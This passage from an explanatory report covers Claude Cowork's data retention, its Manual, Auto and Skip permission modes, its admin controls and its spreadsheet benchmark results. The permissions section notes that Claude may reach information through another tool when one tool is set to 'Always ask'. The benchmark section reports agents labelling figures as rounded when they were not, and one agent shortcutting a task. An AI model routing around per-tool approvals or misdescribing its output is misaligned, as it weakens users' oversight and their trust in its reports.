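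When a user deletes a session, Anthropic deletes the copies Claude fetched from the user's computer, and it clears deleted tasks from its storage systems within 30 days. Cornelißen (2026), in *Cowork nur noch in der Cloud*, concludes that the copies remain until the user deletes the session. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that once a session ends, Anthropic doesn't keep working files that Claude hasn't delivered to the user. It doesn't make clear whether these include copies from the user's computer, so deleting the session is the safer way to have them removed.

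Anthropic can keep some data longer. The limit is five years for de-identified data from users who let it train on their conversations, and two years for material that its safety checks flag. Cornelißen could not establish whether Anthropic treats the fetched files like chat messages for training, and advises users to assume that it does.

The change is most awkward for people in the European Union who use a personal plan for work. The Pro and Max plans do not include the data processing contract that Anthropic gives business customers, and the files may go to servers in the United States. Cornelißen recommends disconnecting any folder that holds customer lists, job applications or other people's personal data. Scheduled tasks need the same attention, since a weekly report on a local folder now sends files to Anthropic every week. A business plan includes the contract, but American authorities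 can still order Anthropic, as an American company, to hand over the data.

Anthropic tells people who want to run tasks locally to use Claude Code in the desktop app, and provides a way to transfer a Cowork task there. The desktop version doesn't require a terminal. Users keep their files on their own computers but lose some of the protection that Cowork's virtual machine gave them.

### Manual and Auto

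Anthropic has also changed how often Claude asks for permission. Cowork now has a Manual setting, in which Claude pauses for approval, and an Auto setting, in which an automatic check reviews most actions and the user sees far fewer prompts. Outside the merged version, a third setting, Skip, turns off both the prompts and the check.

The result also depends on the permission the user has given each connector tool, such as the one that sends email:

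| Permission for the tool | In Manual | In Auto |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Claude uses it without asking | Claude uses it without asking or a check, unless the connector marks it as destructive |
| Needs approval | Claude asks first | Claude uses it unless the check flags the action |
| Always ask | Claude asks first | Claude asks first |
| Blocked | Claude can't use it | Claude can't use it |

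Someone who chose "Always allow" to stop a tool's prompts in Manual may not expect that, for most tools, the setting also switches off the automatic check in Auto. Changing the tool back to "Needs approval" restores the check and adds hardly any interruptions, because Auto shows few prompts anyway.

"Always ask" is the strictest choice short of blocking a tool, but it applies only to that tool. Claude may be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking.

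When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about every step. The check can miss things, and Anthropic suggests Manual for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name.

Anthropic is making Auto the default on every paid plan except Enterprise. This is defensible, because Auto's checker stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did in the Claude Code experiment. But it fits poorly with the July announcement, in which Anthropic assured users that "nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it". In Auto, Claude can send an email that nobody has reviewed if the tool is set to "Needs approval" and the checker finds nothing wrong.

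The prompt before permanent deletion is supposed to appear whenever someone uses Cowork, but Anthropic also says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in Skip. It doesn't explain which rule takes precedence, so a cautious user would assume that Skip offers no protection against deletion.

### What companies can restrict and see

Companies can still choose where Cowork runs their tasks, though individuals no longer can. On 23 October, Anthropic made the merged version, which runs tasks in Anthropic's cloud, generally available to Enterprise customers (*Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, Anthropic, 2026). It stays off unless a company turns it on, and companies that prefer the separate Cowork can keep running tasks on employees' computers.

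According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, cloud sessions are on by default for Team customers, though an owner can turn them off. On Enterprise plans they are off until an owner turns them on and chooses which groups of employees may use them. Healthcare organisations that apply Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, can't use cloud sessions, so Anthropic still relies on the local design for their patients' records.

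Administrators can also do the following:

- Turn off Auto, the built-in browser or the Chrome extension.
- Make employees approve connector tools that change data afresh in each task, which is the default.
- Require employees to register a trusted device and to have signed in recently before they use the cloud.
- Install plugins for everyone, or hide them.

They can't stop employees from creating projects.

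In Enterprise organisations, the network setting blocks access by default, but it applies only to code in the sandbox. Claude can still search the web, open pages from the results and use connectors unless an administrator turns those features off separately.

In June, Cowork activity didn't appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of what employees do with Claude. The Compliance API now covers Cowork. Owners can also send a stream of events to their own monitoring software, showing which tools Claude used, which files it opened and what employees approved. Anthropic says the stream does not replace an audit log.

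Records of local sessions are harder to manage because the history is stored on each employee's computer. Enterprise administrators can retrieve it but can't delete it centrally. However, a company can now run its own security software inside the local virtual machine, though not in a cloud session, which runs on Anthropic's machines. The feature, which security teams had wanted since the launch, is in beta.

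## What people use Cowork for and how well it does office work

Coding made up only 8.7% of Cowork sessions in usage data that Anthropic released on 7 July 2026, when it brought Cowork to the web and phones. Business processes and content were the largest kinds of work, according to *Claude Cowork comes to web and mobile* (Stan, 2026).

The coding share is low partly because Anthropic divides work between its products. Stan explains that users can send every request to one continuous conversation in Dispatch, which sends programming jobs to Claude Code and other jobs to Cowork. The 8.7% therefore covers only Cowork, and programming may make up much more of people's overall work with Claude.

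### What the conversations produce

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) has more detailed data, but it mostly combines Cowork with ordinary chat. Anthropic continuously samples conversations, and an automatic classifier labels each one as work, personal use or coursework and assigns its main output to one of more than 30 types.

Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. In work conversations, documents and reports were most common at 20%, ahead of explanations (9%), email drafts (7%), and analyses and summaries (6%). Personal use accounted for about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

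These figures probably describe chat better than Cowork, since explaining something or suggesting a recipe doesn't require an agent. Anthropic's comparison with Claude Code also combines chat and Cowork. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one user prompt in a Claude Code session. Like Claude Code, Cowork is meant to finish long jobs from one request, so its own figure may be closer to Claude Code's.

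### The limits of a company's own data

Usage records show what people did, which is an advantage over asking them. But outsiders can't check how Anthropic classified private conversations, and the company chose which categories to publish.

The records also can't show what happened after the session. A user may have sent Claude's report to a client, spent two hours correcting it or thrown it away, and it would count as one document in each case.

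A share of sessions is also different from a share of working time. If coding sessions lasted four times as long as the others, for example, 8.7% of sessions would take up about 28% of the time. The percentages also don't show how many people use Cowork, and July's estimate of 500,000 exposed users is a poor substitute for a customer count.

### MBABench

The most detailed tests of Cowork itself cover financial spreadsheets. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 18 agents on building complete workbooks, while most earlier benchmarks required a single formula or an answer about an existing table. The 202 tasks (a count given in the team's later paper) came from two financial modelling competitions and a training course for bankers.

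In one task, "Bread and Butter", the agent receives a PDF about the purchase of a fictional company called Macrohard. It has to build linked forecasts of the company's profits, assets and cash, and then calculate the buyer's annual return over ten years.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the workbooks against reference solutions. It passed or failed each workbook on a list of criteria for accuracy, formulas and formatting, and Yen and colleagues combined the results into a score out of 100. The model's verdicts matched 92% of 408 verdicts by human experts.

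Formulas matter because other people have to use the workbook. If an analyst has typed in next year's revenue as a number instead of a formula, it won't change when a manager lowers the growth rate from 5% to 3%. Formulas can also be wrong when the answer is right. Claude's ordinary web chat once added up the wrong four quarters, but the quarterly figures were so similar that its final answers were still correct, so a grader that checked only the answers would have missed the mistake.

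Cowork, running Claude Fable 5, was the strongest agent overall. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were close behind those based on Fable 5. Claude Code scored highest on easy tasks, with 92.4. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, scored highest, with 72.6, on medium-hard tasks, which recent graduates could not do without help from an experienced modeller.

Cowork may have had an advantage over the coding agents. Solutions to public competition tasks may exist online, so Yen and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex behind a firewall that kept them off the web. Cowork ran on Anthropic's servers, outside that firewall, so it could have looked up solutions, though there is no evidence that it did.

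### A company valued day by day

In October, largely the same team published a harder test, *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026). Finance experts wrote its 101 tasks, which were new and so had no published solutions. The longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. This time Cowork ran Claude Fable 5.1 and, separately, Claude Opus 5.

The task "DayMonthYear" would take a person about nine hours. The agent has to forecast a company's accounts for every day of ten years, work out what the company is worth, and answer 130 questions. None of the steps is very difficult, but a mistake in one affects those that follow:

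1. The agent builds the accounts for 3,653 days. If it forgets to take one $100 expense out of cash, the cash balance is $100 too high on every later day.
2. Some costs are given as a daily average but fall only on weekdays. An average of $100 a day has to become $140 from Monday to Friday, so that the week still adds up to $700.
3. The agent adds up the days to get monthly totals. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. Dividing the year's $36,500 by 12 would give $3,041.67 for both, which is wrong.
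4. The agent converts future cash into its value on 20 July 2027. Excel's standard function gives the value on 31 December 2026, which is 201 days too early. At a discount rate of 10%, leaving out those days would make the company look about 5% too cheap.
5. The discount rate depends on the value of the company's shares, which in turn depends on the discount rate. Suppose the company has $40 million of debt costing 5%, and shareholders expect 10%. If the agent guesses that the shares are worth $60 million, the average rate is 8%. If the model then values the shares at $80 million, the rate should have been 8.33%, so the agent has to recalculate until the two figures agree.

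Cowork with Fable 5.1 was the only agent to answer all 130 questions correctly. Seven agents misread one question and gave a balance of $933.6 million instead of the cash movement of $26.4 million. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, forecast 120 months instead of 3,653 days, which avoided most of the work.

Cowork's workbook still failed. It used fixed dates and a fixed ten-year period, so an analyst who wanted to start a year later would have to rebuild part of it. It also broke when important inputs changed substantially. The workbook would have worked well for someone who needed the 130 answers once, but not for a finance department that planned to update the model every quarter.

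### Few workbooks pass

To pass a task in MBABench-2.0, an agent had to answer every question correctly and break no more than eight of the 105 to 126 quality criteria that applied. It could break at most one of the most important criteria, and Cowork broke two on the DayMonthYear task. The criteria ranged from flexible dates to number alignment. Every agent received a page of house standards like those a firm gives its staff, but not the criteria.

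Snorkel AI's benchmark page *Agents' Last Exam* lists the leaders on MBABench-2.0. Codex with GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 16 tasks (15.8%). Claude Code with Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT with GPT-6 Astra followed with eight tasks each (7.9%). Cowork is not one of the three, so it probably passed eight at most. Each agent tried each task only once, so some of the gap between 16 and eight could be luck.

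The 16% pass rate can't be compared with a human result, because Poeltl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks human modellers would pass. Their automatic grader also missed about 11% of the faults that human experts found, so some of the workbooks that passed probably should have failed.

The average scores give a very different impression. Claude Code with Fable 5.1 averaged 90.1 out of 100 at its highest effort setting, though an agent could score around 50 by returning the original file unchanged. The pass rate is a better guide for someone who has to send the workbook to a client.

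Cowork did better on the numbers alone. Fable 5.1 was narrowly the most accurate model when it ran in Cowork or Claude Code. The most accurate agent got every answer right on 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder, and on 45% of the hardest.

### Typical errors

Across all the agents, 44% of the attempts with wrong answers went wrong because the agent misread the instructions. For example, one agent paid employees a full month's salary twice a month. Another 28% went wrong because of poor professional judgement, such as repaying debt from cash when the company had an unused credit line. In most of the rest, the agent made mistakes in building or delivering the workbook, such as leaving answer cells empty.

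The strongest agents made far fewer building errors than the weaker ones, but misreading and poor judgement still accounted for 85% of the Claude and GPT agents' wrong attempts. Cowork's instructions tell it to ask questions before starting most jobs, but in the first MBABench, the software that operated the products automatically skipped such questions and told the agent to continue. A user who answered them might have prevented some of the misreadings.

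With Fable 5.1, Cowork usually recorded where each input came from, gave important inputs clear names and compared its results with outside benchmarks, which most other agents did not do. But it wrote long formulas that were hard to check. On one hard task, it got the right answers with nested formulas spread across about 150,000 cells. It also labelled figures "rounded to $0.01" when it had only hidden the extra decimals.

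In one workbook that Cowork made with Opus 5, 18 formulas meant to detect mistakes returned errors themselves. Cowork also made some columns so narrow that Excel displayed hash signs instead of the results. The hash signs are easy to fix, but an office worker who relied on the broken checks could miss a serious mistake.

Savant Labs' *The Intelligence Trap* reports another test of Cowork itself, on finance work. Cowork could usually filter, combine and rearrange data from plain English instructions, and it did well with long PDFs and invoices. Savant Labs, a software vendor, ran the test itself, and its praise is for how well Cowork understood requests and planned its approach. The MBABench results suggest that good understanding and planning predict correct numbers fairly well on easy tasks but much less well on hard ones.

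### ChatGPT Work and Microsoft Copilot

In 2025, before Cowork came out, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Agent, an agent for office tasks that could use a browser and a terminal. On the first MBABench, it did much worse than the leading products and spent about as long on hard tasks as on easy ones.

A closer rival is ChatGPT Work, which was available by October 2026. Paying users switch from Chat to Work on ChatGPT's website, similar to how Claude users switched from chat to Cowork before Anthropic merged the two. The first MBABench tested ChatGPT Work with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the second tested it with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

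MBABench-2.0 offers the most direct comparison of Cowork and ChatGPT Work. Cowork, with Fable 5.1, was slightly more accurate. ChatGPT Work's files were better prepared for printing, and its formulas usually still worked when the inputs changed. Formulas that failed after such changes were one of Cowork's faults on DayMonthYear. But ChatGPT Work never named its important inputs, and it compared its results only with other figures in the same workbook. Both products also labelled figures as rounded when they were not.

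The results slightly favor Cowork for buyers who mainly need correct numbers, and ChatGPT Work for those who need a workbook that other people can print and adjust. But they cover only financial spreadsheets, and both companies have changed their products often. Neither company shows a version number, so Poeltl and colleagues recorded the date of every attempt. OpenAI and Anthropic both helped fund the study.

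MBABench tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's add-ins for Microsoft Excel. In the first version, both add-ins produced worse workbooks than Claude's ordinary web chat. In the second, the Claude models got about as many answers right in the Excel add-in as in Cowork, but explained their formulas less and finished the sheets less carefully. Neither version tested Microsoft's own agent. By April, Microsoft was trying out Cowork's technology in Copilot, so comparing it with Cowork could partly mean comparing Anthropic's work with itself.

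### Tests of models without Cowork

A model's score in one product is a weak guide to its performance in another, as the difference between the add-in and Cowork shows. On the first MBABench, Fable 5 did much better in Anthropic's products than in a simpler program the researchers wrote. But that program stopped after 15 rounds, which may explain some of the gap.

Several tests of office work leave out Cowork. Despite its name, *EvoCowork* (2026) reports results for Claude Code and two other agents, on 60 tasks that can involve several linked documents. Claude Code averaged about 72% on the easiest fifth of the tasks, 10% on the hard tasks and almost zero on the hardest fifth. *EvoCowork* based its difficulty levels partly on how well agents did, which makes the drop look steeper. The agents left out required files in 27 of 180 attempts.

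Rankings also depend heavily on the test. Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* on 20 October with 76.67%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which covers financial analyst work, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.40% and Gemini 3.8 Flash came second with 61.44%. Yet Gemini 3.8 Flash passed no tasks in MBABench-2.0. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional work more broadly, Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 first with 38.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 34.2%.

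Newer models are now available than those used in either Cowork test. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, according to Kryukov and Petrov (2026), and replaced the Fable 5 used in the first MBABench. Opus 5.5 followed later that month, but MBABench-2.0 did not include it. Fable 5.2 came out after the second test. Cowork may therefore do better now, though it still tended to use long formulas and fixed dates after the change from Fable 5 to 5.1.

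In a test of junior investment bankers' tasks, bankers reviewed the work of older models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They judged none of the outputs ready to send to a client, but more than half said they would use them as a starting point, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. The time this saves depends on how long the corrections take. A banker can probably spot a missing unit in seconds, but may need an afternoon to find a mistake in 150,000 cells of nested formulas.
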